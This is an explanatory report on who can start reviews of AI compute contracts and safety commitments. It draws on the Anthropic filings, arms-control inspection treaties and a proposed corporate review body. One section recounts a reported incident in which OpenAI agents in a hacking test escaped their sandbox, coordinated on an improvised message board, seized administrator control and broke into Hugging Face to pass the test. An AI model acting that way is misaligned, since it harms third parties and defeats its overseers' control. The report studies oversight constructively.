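# Who should be able to start a review of AI compute and model commitments

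## What are compute and model commitments, and what does standing to review them mean?

Companies that develop advanced AI models make two kinds of commitment that matter to outsiders. Compute commitments are promises to pay for computing capacity (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models), often for many years ahead. Model commitments are promises to handle models in certain ways, such as testing them for dangerous abilities before release. Either kind may need checking because a company might have fallen behind on payments or skipped a test, or because conditions might have changed so much that the commitment no longer makes sense. A review is a structured examination of whether someone kept a commitment, or whether the commitment should change. Standing is the recognised right to have a request for review considered, whatever its outcome.

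The word "standing" comes from the courts, where a judge decides whether a person may bring a case before considering its merits. Few people have written about AI commitments in terms of standing, so this report has to borrow the idea from law and older review systems.

### Compute commitments

A compute commitment is a binding promise to buy, supply, lease or finance computing capacity for AI. The parties to such a contract, called counterparties, are typically a developer and a cloud company or chip supplier.

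Many of the largest contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Suppose a developer reserves capacity at $100 million a month and needs only 60% of it one month. It would owe $60 million under pay-as-you-go terms, but under take-or-pay it owes the full $100 million, which makes each unit of computing it used cost two-thirds more.

Buyers also generally don't start paying until the supplier delivers the capacity, and a very large data centre can take 24 to 36 months to build. Much of the cash cost of contracts from 2025 and 2026 therefore falls in 2027 and 2028, according to Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule*.

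Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has such contracts. Mint's *Explained* reports that it must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 or pay the difference, and that it can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. The Google contract is similar. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus that Reuters saw (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). Other deals, such as the one with SpaceX, are looser. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes that deal as a spending ceiling with a 90-day exit after an initial period.

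The scale of Anthropic's commitments became public when it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that the amended filing of 10 November put purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that about half of the total falls due through 2030, and that a further $150 billion to $175 billion is in arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. Not all of the $900.9 billion is take-or-pay. In the September draft, when the figure was $518 billion, Anthropic said that about 80% was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use. That share may not hold for the larger total.

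Outsiders had trouble learning even this much. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing on 26 October, and filled it in only on 2 November. In the meantime, reporters made their own estimates. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* estimated at least $417 billion, while Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, got as high as $750 billion by counting chip leases.

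### Model commitments

A model commitment is a developer's promise about how it will train, test, secure, release or limit a model. Many of these promises take the "if-then" form described in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. In the primer's worked example, the capability is giving a malicious actor enough interactive advice to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A trigger is an event or finding that justifies a review under a rule or contract. A test result showing that a model was close to having that capability would be a natural trigger, and a missed payment is an obvious one for compute contracts.

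Some developers publish their promises as a safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 has been in force since July, covers reports on the risks of its models and how outsiders review them. Anthropic can rewrite the policy and has done so. In the first version, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy. Under the new version, it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

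Limits on use work differently, because customers accept them as a condition of access. Anthropic does not allow its tools to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. Customers bound by such limits can press the company to loosen them, as the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, did in the same week of February 2026 when he gave Anthropic a few days to relax those terms. Customers can also break the terms. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, and Mint thought they likely included other AI laboratories training their models on Claude's answers.

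The third example is a voluntary pledge to a government. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies. These included testing models with teams of mock attackers, sharing information about dangers, and protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Apple signed in 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

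The study's evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the results don't cover current models or any newer pledges. A score of zero meant that the researchers found insufficient public proof, not that they found a breach. A company may protect its model weights well but have good security reasons not to disclose how, and some of the companies that scored zero largely do not develop models. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish the evidence. The study therefore measures how much an outsider could confirm, which was about half on average. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to a flaw in the pledges' design, because nobody set up a way to monitor the pledges or to tell the public how the companies were carrying them out.

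### Why the two kinds of commitment meet

Compute contracts and safety policies are mostly matters for different departments, but both are relevant when a developer considers pausing a model.

Suppose a safety concern leads the developer in the $100 million-a-month example to halt a training run, leaving half of the contracted capacity idle for three months. The halt would save $150 million under pay-as-you-go terms. Under take-or-pay terms, the developer would still owe that money, which makes pausing more expensive.

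Holding back a release could also reduce sales quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported, though some of those customers would presumably have kept using older models. Most customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn point out, while the amount Anthropic owes its suppliers stays the same. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 averages about $5.9 billion a month, compared with revenue of about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue is growing fast, so the comparison overstates the strain, but it gives an idea of how little spare money Anthropic would have during a long pause. Anthropic has warned that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV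 Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

All this is inferred from contract terms and accounts. It does not show that any developer has kept a model going because of a compute bill, and there are reasons to think the effect is sometimes small. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic runs its compute as one pool for all purposes and says customers want more than it can supply. Capacity freed by stopping one training run could therefore go to paying customers the same day. That works less well for a broad pause. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 and serving customers at most 27%, so sales would have to more than triple to use all the compute freed by a complete halt in research. The effect also depends on how a contract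 counts its minimum. If the minimum runs over ten years, heavy use later can make up for a quarter of low use.

Anthropic has said publicly that it wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development, as R&D World reported. A company can mean that and still sign contracts that make slowing down or pausing expensive. Amazon has a contract it can enforce if Anthropic underspends, and every reason to do so, but there may be no counterparty to object if Anthropic weakens its own safety policy. Whether anyone outside the company can ask for a review then depends on standing.

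### Standing, and who does what in a review

Before anyone judges a complaint's merits (whether it is right), the request for review must pass a first check called screening. This check establishes whether the person making the request is entitled to do so (standing), whether the request concerns a promise the review covers, and whether it arrived in time. A sound complaint can fail screening because the wrong person brought it, and a request that passes can still fail on the merits.

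A school exam illustrates the four roles in a review. A tutor notices that the examiner added up the page totals wrongly on a pupil's marked paper. The exam board accepts re-mark requests only from pupils, so the tutor is only an observer, the person or body that notices a possible trigger. The pupil requests a re-mark and becomes the initiator, whose request obliges someone to consider or open a review. A second examiner is the reviewer, who examines the evidence and makes findings. A grading panel is the decision-maker, which decides what happens after the findings. It may leave the grade unchanged if the missing marks do not bring the pupil up to the next grade boundary.

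Standing does not depend on being right. The pupil has it even if the sums turn out to be correct, and the tutor lacks it despite having spotted a real mistake. If the pupil had spotted the mistake herself, she would have been both observer and initiator. In an ordinary class test, a single teacher might hold all four roles by noticing the mistake, reopening the paper, adding up the marks again and changing the grade.

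Standing can include the right to demand evidence, escalate a concern or appeal. A demand for evidence is a request that the other side must answer with documents, data or access; the pupil might ask for a copy of her marked paper. Escalation means moving a concern to a body with more authority than the one that first received it, as when the school office ignores her and she writes to the exam board. An appeal is a request for another body to reconsider a finding, a decision or a refusal to act. She can appeal only after one of these, but she can demand evidence earlier. Someone may also have one of these rights without another. A cloud supplier, for example, might be entitled to see a developer's accounts but not to appeal the developer's decision to release a model.

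Anthropic has built one such right into its safety policy. In April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external review of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The trustees are intended to be independent and to have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can generally elect a majority of the board, which also gives it some influence over the people who decide.

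Several other classes of people and bodies could hold standing over AI commitments:

- Counterparties, such as compute suppliers and business customers, have a contract with the developer.
- Lenders have loan agreements containing covenants, which are promises whose breach gives the lenders defined rights.
- Shareholders own part of a company, and donors have given money to a non-profit body for a stated purpose.
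- Auditors and outside evaluators examine a company's accounts, controls or models.
- Public authorities, such as regulators and attorneys general, act under powers that the law gives them.
- Affected communities live with the consequences of a data centre or a model, and public-interest groups may speak for them.

Having your interests considered is a weaker position than holding any of these rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose beside profit), Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with that purpose and with the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects. That duty alone does not establish whether anyone has to answer a letter from a resident near a data centre.

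Standing also does not stop an action by itself. A veto is the power to stop an action regardless of what a review finds. A rule has suspensive effect if it requires the disputed action to pause during the review or appeal. Under a take-or-pay contract of $100 million a month, a pause that leaves half the contract idle for three months costs $150 million, even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

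## How does a right to start a review differ from a veto?

Standing lets someone request a review but, unlike a veto, doesn't let them block a decision. Suppose a business customer suspects that a developer skipped a promised safety test on a new model. If the customer has standing, someone has to consider its request for a review. The reviewer may then find that the developer ran the test, or the decision-maker may accept that the test was skipped and still release the model. If the customer has a veto, it can block the release for as long as it objects, even if the developer ran every test it promised.

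A veto can only stop things, so it isn't simply a stronger form of standing. If a developer needs a lender's consent to borrow more, the lender can refuse, but its refusal doesn't oblige anyone to examine the developer's accounts. Standing can also cover a failure to act, such as not publishing a promised risk report, where a veto would have nothing to block. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to request external review of Anthropic's risk reports is standing without a veto, since it does not in itself let the trustees hold back a model.

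### When a review pauses the disputed action

A review with suspensive effect falls between a simple right to start a review and a veto. The initiator can't decide the outcome, but the request works as a veto until the review ends. How much power this gives the initiator depends on how much each day of delay harms the other side.

In a hypothetical case, any qualifying request for review obliges Anthropic to stop using the computing capacity it buys from SpaceX for 14 days. Anthropic still owes the full price and can't make up the lost use later. It expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or about $102 million a day, so the stop would waste about $1.4 billion. The true figure could be lower, because the real deal reportedly works as a spending ceiling and Anthropic might not owe the whole amount. It could also be higher, because $1.4 billion is only the price of the capacity and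 leaves out any lost sales.

Suppose the complaint is weak, and both sides expect the reviewer to reject it. Anthropic would still be better off giving the initiator anything worth less than $1.4 billion to withdraw the request. If filing costs the initiator $1 million, any settlement above that amount would leave the initiator better off too, and splitting the difference would come to about $700 million. Instead of cash, a supplier might want a higher price on its next contract, and a customer might want free usage. A competitor might refuse to settle because it would benefit from Anthropic's chips sitting idle for two weeks.

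Capping the delay at three days would limit the money Anthropic could waste to about $306 million. A bad complaint could still waste a lot of money, and a cap weakens good complaints as much as bad ones.

A separate test for interim pauses handles this problem better. The request opens the review, but nothing stops unless the initiator also persuades the reviewer that a pause is worth its cost. The reviewer might consider how likely the complaint is to succeed and whether the harm would become permanent before the findings arrive. If a weak complaint has a 5% chance of winning a 14-day pause, Anthropic's expected loss falls from $1.4 billion to about $70 million. A strong complaint would still be likely to win a pause. Courts apply similar tests when asked to pause an action during an appeal. The drawback is that the reviewer has to make an important decision early, with little evidence.

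It would be reasonable to review many compute disputes without pausing the action under review. If a developer and a supplier disagree over a bill, one can later repay the other with interest. Reviewing without a pause works badly when nobody can undo the action. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a finding two weeks later that it should have kept them secret would be of little use, because thousands of people might already have copies. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger for some model commitments than for most compute commitments.

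### Two arms-control treaties with opposite defaults

A request for review can be a burden even if nothing is paused, and someone has to decide how easily a review should go ahead. Arms-control treaties offer two detailed answers, but they govern relations between states, so any lesson for AI companies is by analogy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that governments comply. Under *Article IX*, any member state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another member state. Preparations begin after the OPCW's Director-General, who heads its staff, checks that the request contains the required information. The suspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its point of entry.

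The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the vote, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspection.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions, has the opposite default, so an inspection needs a vote in favour to go ahead. The Centre for International Law's text of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lets any state party request an on-site inspection. The state must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, on information from its own technical means, such as satellites, or on both. The suspected state has up to 72 hours to explain itself. The treaty's 51-seat Executive Council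 must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and preparations stop unless at least 30 members vote for the inspection.

A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 council members vote to stop it, while a nuclear inspection needs 30 votes to start. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as supporting a chemical weapons inspection or opposing a nuclear one. If ten members of each council supported an inspection, ten opposed it and the rest abstained, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead and the nuclear one would not.

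A state that requests a chemical weapons inspection needs only 11 Council members to decline to block it. A state that requests a nuclear inspection needs 30 governments to vote openly for inspecting another government, so 22 abstentions are enough to defeat the request. Both treaties give the requesting state standing, since even the nuclear council must consider the request and vote within four days. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a strong presumption that the inspection will happen.

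Neither treaty lets the requesting state decide what the inspection shows. The inspectors report their findings, and the Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the requesting state abused its right. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that abused the right may have to pay some of the costs. The test-ban treaty has harsher penalties, even though its requests face the more demanding vote. If its Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to serve on the Council.

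The test-ban treaty's default also changes once an inspection is under way. Within 25 days of approval, the inspectors must send the Council a progress report. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members (26 of 51) votes within 72 hours to end it. Opponents who could have defeated the request by abstaining now have to win a vote. The inspectors need a new majority if they want to drill or to stay longer than 60 days. A review of an AI developer could likewise continue by default once open, but the reviewer would need fresh approval for anything much more intrusive, such as direct access to a model's weights.

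No state has used either rule. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Convention took effect, and July 2025. The nuclear rule has never been available because the test ban treaty takes effect only after 44 specific countries ratify it, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Nine of those ratifications were still missing at the start of September, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States and China signed but never ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which they deny. An on-site inspection might help settle such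 a dispute, but no state can request one until the treaty takes effect.

The chemical weapons record is harder to explain, because there have been many allegations. Ukraine had reported over 10,000 breaches since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) notes that its staff cannot start an investigation on their own initiative, whatever the allegations. States have instead asked for other missions, which the OPCW arranged case by case in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. In a note, the OPCW attributes this to the nature of today's chemical weapons threats and says the treaty's drafters had a different security environment in mind.

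No one has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though a request would be very hard to block. The right to request one may still have deterred some cheating, but the absence of requests can't confirm that. This record also can't show which default works better.

### Who could request and block inspections under a draft AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group concerned with extinction risk from AI, has drafted a treaty that uses challenge inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs and monitor the chips that could carry them out. Inspectors could visit a site if there were credible information about dangerous AI activities there, such as a hidden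 data centre.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any country in the coalition could request an inspection. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so either country could block any request. The draft models this mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the Convention's default, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members oppose it.

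The draft also leaves out the Convention's rule that the inspected state may not vote. If Brazil asked for an inspection of a site in China, China could refuse in the Council. If the Council approved a request, the inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours, but it would also have to approve the inspectors, which would give it another chance to obstruct the inspection. The technical body that runs the coalition's daily work would help keep lists of inspectors approved in advance, which should reduce that risk. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

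Scher and colleagues justify concentrating so much power in the United States and China by arguing that no such agreement would be viable without both countries and that a small council can respond quickly. Each of the two would also run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body knows. If China blocked an American request, the United States would therefore still have plenty of information, while Brazil would have much less if its request were blocked.

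Blocking a request also doesn't remove the suspicion behind it. The draft lets any member take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. A government that can't get an inspection may feel that it has to act on less evidence than it would like. That seems a good reason to make inspections easier to obtain than the draft does, at least by excluding the inspected country from the vote.

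Other parts of the draft give the United States and China a veto over AI development itself. Medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could withhold it. The technical body could also pause a run that showed worrying capabilities until it judged the run safe, with no fixed time limit, although the United States or China could override it. Emergency changes to the size thresholds, by contrast, would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. The draft has no legal force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

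### A company review body with standing and one veto

A company could, without waiting for a treaty, give its staff a right to start reviews. Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind, published a detailed plan for such a right in 2026, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It applies to a company that sells AI to bodies such as armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. The company would make two model commitments. Its AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and it would not profile people from bulk data unless they were already specific subjects of investigation.

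A Review Body of seven senior staff would check contracts against these promises. The company's chief scientist would appoint its members, with at least four from AI research and two from the teams that work on government contracts. The plan doesn't cover general-purpose computing capacity, so the company could rent plain servers to the same army without a review.

Any employee in a unit that develops, deploys or supports the covered AI systems could report a possible violation, anonymously if they wished. The Review Body's staff would have ten business days to assess the report and recommend whether to open a formal review. The employee would therefore be entitled to an answer but couldn't insist on a review. If new information came to light, whoever supplied it, any two of the Review Body's seven members could start a review of a contract already in force. An outsider's tip could therefore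 lead to a review, but only if two members took it up.

Employees who work on a particular deployment would have a more direct way to start a review. They could ask the Review Body whether the deployment complies with the standards, and it would have to answer within ten business days. If the standards plausibly applied to the deployment and the Review Body had not yet reviewed it, asking the question would start a review.

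The company would have to wait for a review before signing sensitive new contracts. The Review Body would have ten business days and could extend that once, by up to ten more, by issuing a written hold. If it issued neither a hold nor an adverse finding in time, the contract could proceed. This suspensive effect would last at most about four weeks, which greatly limits the sort of bargaining in the SpaceX example.

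The cap is a little less strict than it looks. The clock starts only when the Review Body confirms that it has complete documentation, and the Review Body defines what counts as complete. If resignations left it with fewer than four members, sensitive new contracts would also have to wait for replacements, whom the chief scientist would have 30 days to appoint.

An adverse finding would not block a contract. The chief scientist or chief executive would have to either start correcting the problem or explain in writing why the company would go ahead anyway, and nobody more junior could make that choice. Each year, the Review Body would tell AI employees, but not the public, how many findings had been overridden, which leader had overridden them, and whether it still disagreed. The written explanations would remain confidential. Six of the Review Body's seven members, or five for findings about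 the use of force, could also send a dispute to a board committee, but the committee would not have to act. Turner gives this right to escalate as an example of the less important provisions meant as bargaining chips.

The Review Body would have a veto on one matter. The company would need its approval to remove, change or bypass the systems that monitor how government customers use its AI, or the company's ability to suspend those customers. Turner argues for this because all the other oversight depends on these systems. A veto makes sense here, since a company that switched off its monitoring would also remove the evidence for any later request for review. Turner calls this the only area in which the Review Body decides, but there is arguably another. If Congress passed an adequate law, the company could retire one of the two promises only if five members of the Review Body agreed.

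No one had adopted the plan when it came out. Turner offered it as a starting point for adoption efforts and wrote that no major cloud provider had adopted a comparable framework.

### Is standing without a veto toothless?

The obvious objection to Turner's plan is that managers could ignore it. A chief executive who wanted a contract badly enough could override every finding, write an explanation each time and accept a higher number in an internal report. The review might make matters worse, because the company could tell critics that it had a careful process without changing what it sold.

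Turner replies that overriding a finding would still have consequences. Someone senior would have to answer the specific finding in writing, which is harder than never discussing it. Colleagues would see how many findings had been overridden. Employees on a deployment could learn that leadership had overridden a finding about it, and the company then couldn't require them to keep working on it. That could matter more than the report to a company that competes for scarce AI researchers. Management also couldn't quietly abolish the Review Body, because it would have to give AI employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to avoid a repeat of Google's 2018 AI principles, which in Turner's view quietly lost their force.

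How much pressure an override puts on management depends on who hears about it. Turner designed the Review Body's records to fall under attorney-client privilege, so that people suing the company could not obtain them, but the company could choose to release them in its own defence. This makes the plan easier for a company to accept, but it also means that someone harmed under a contract might never learn that the Review Body had warned against it. Publishing the yearly count of overrides would put more pressure on management without revealing contract details.

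There is little evidence for either side. Turner's framework contains no data on whether forced explanations change decisions, and no one has adopted it, so it has no track record. Of the cases above, Ukraine comes closest to supporting the objection. According to the UK government, three OPCW reports had confirmed multiple violations along the front line by October 2025, yet Dutch and German intelligence services had concluded in July of that year that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons. Confirmed findings evidently did not end the violations. But a government at war probably cares much less about embarrassment than a company cares about what its staff and customers think, and the OPCW had not yet named the perpetrators. It is also impossible to say how much worse the violations would have been without the reports.

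If a company adopted Turner's plan, its annual reports would provide better evidence within a few years, because they would show how many adverse findings management had corrected and how many it had overridden. A low number of overrides would still be hard to interpret, because managers could be taking the findings seriously or the Review Body could have learned not to make findings that managers would reject.

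## Why might the party that sees a trigger not be the one entitled to start the review?

People who notice a problem usually have some access to the evidence, but they may have reasons to stay quiet or exaggerate, or they may misread what they saw. Many systems therefore let them report a concern but leave someone else to decide whether to open a review. Under Turner's plan, for example, an outsider's tip can lead to a review only if two Review Body members take it up. This filters out weak complaints, but the people deciding can also set aside a good one. Something like that happened at OpenAI in the weeks before its AI agents broke into another company in July 2026.

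### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) could hack. The test environment should have had no open internet access, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for anything that would help them pass the test.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem earlier, according to the company's August technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

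On 4 July the agents' activity disabled an internal system. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, so they replaced it with a rebuilt version, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not realised that the message board existed or why it mattered. An important part of what the observers knew never reached the people who could have ordered a wider review, even though both groups worked for the same company.

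Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. When the company tried to analyse its evidence, the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it used a freely downloadable model on its own machines instead.

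OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to a store of stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). By then, Hugging Face had known about the damage for about a week without knowing its source. OpenAI had records of the source during that time but didn't know about the damage.

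### Who could demand evidence from OpenAI

Hugging Face was the victim, but that did not by itself entitle it to see OpenAI's logs. It could cooperate with OpenAI, as it did, or go to the police and the courts.

State attorneys general could compel answers. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, six weeks after the break-in ended, and California served one around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invited anyone with information about such incidents to send it in. Anyone could report what they had seen, but only the state could issue the subpoena. In November California sued, alleging that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI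 replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

The most detailed outside account came from people with no power to compel anything. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI says it invited the researchers. The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, and two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, started work that evening.

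METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, because agents first gained administrator access on 26 June and the attacks on Hugging Face effectively ended on 13 July. This left out the message boards of May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six resembled those on METR's published list, and OpenAI added the seventh. METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked well.

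OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR kept the right to tell readers whether the report failed to mention important redactions, and it reported no such omissions. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

The researchers got only part of the access METR had publicly asked for. They received about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. They could request more data, but OpenAI decided whether to provide it. In early August, METR proposed a broader set of records as an option, and OpenAI chose the faster option of continuing without them. OpenAI later changed its mind and supplied over a thousand transcripts from a wider search.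 The researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two.

OpenAI was generous by industry standards, and METR said so. But OpenAI also initiated METR's review of it, which shaped what METR could find. The 27 June alert fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered why staff had let the test continue. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told reporters that the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Neither METR nor Redwood had a right to extend the investigation to the break-in.

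### Reasons to let someone else start the review

METR's report also shows how an observer can have a conflict of interest. In a footnote, METR says it depends on good working relationships with AI companies. Its researchers knew that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting them back, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. METR stands by its conclusions, but if it alone could open the next review, it would have a reason to hesitate that an initiator needing nothing from the company would not.

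Confidentiality can stop an observer from explaining its concern. The METR and Redwood researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI limited them to quoting 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. If they had found signs of a different break-in, they could not have published them without OpenAI's agreement. If a separate party could lawfully receive confidential information and start the review, such an observer would not have to choose between staying silent and breaching a contract. Intermediaries like this are not unusual. Bondholders often act through a trustee, and a panel of scientists can alert the European Commission to a risky model.

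Employees may also fear for their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he was dismissed partly because he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. A colleague who saw this dispute might report anonymously or not at all. It is hard to start a review anonymously, because the initiator may have to answer questions, supply more evidence and appeal a refusal. Anonymous reporting is much easier if another body can adopt the complaint as its own.

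Some alarms are wrong, and acting on them can be disruptive. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, three days after their launch. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way around one model's safeguards. It argued that the technique involved only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. A quick technical check by someone other than the source of the alarm might have avoided the shutdown if Anthropic was right, but waiting for that check could have been dangerous if it was wrong.

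Competitors have reasons to complain about each other. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. ArcaMax reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, accusing Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of colluding as Musk tried to attack the company. The court dismissed Musk's claims because they came too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had misled him. A competitor may still be right, and it probably understands the technology better than most regulators do. If a neutral body decides whether to take up the competitor's evidence, it can use that knowledge without letting the competitor tie up a rival in reviews whenever it likes.

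### Police patrols, fire alarms and who exposes fraud

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, is the classic account of oversight that relies on outsiders. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of government agencies' actions on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups look into agencies' decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which save legislators from spending time on agencies that are behaving well and direct them to violations that somebody cares about. In their view, critics who saw little patrolling had mistaken this preference for neglect of oversight.

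Their argument concerns American politics, but the distinction carries over to AI fairly well. The subpoenas that followed Hugging Face's disclosure were responses to a fire alarm. Something closer to a patrol took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this uncovered several unknown vulnerabilities. Fire alarms work only if someone who is willing to raise one can see the problem. The agents' activity inside OpenAI in May and June was largely invisible to outsiders, so a system that relied on outside complaints would have started a review in July at the earliest.

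Corporate fraud offers better data on who notices wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read press coverage and other records to find who first revealed each fraud. They credited employees with 17% of detections, auditors with 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, with 7%.

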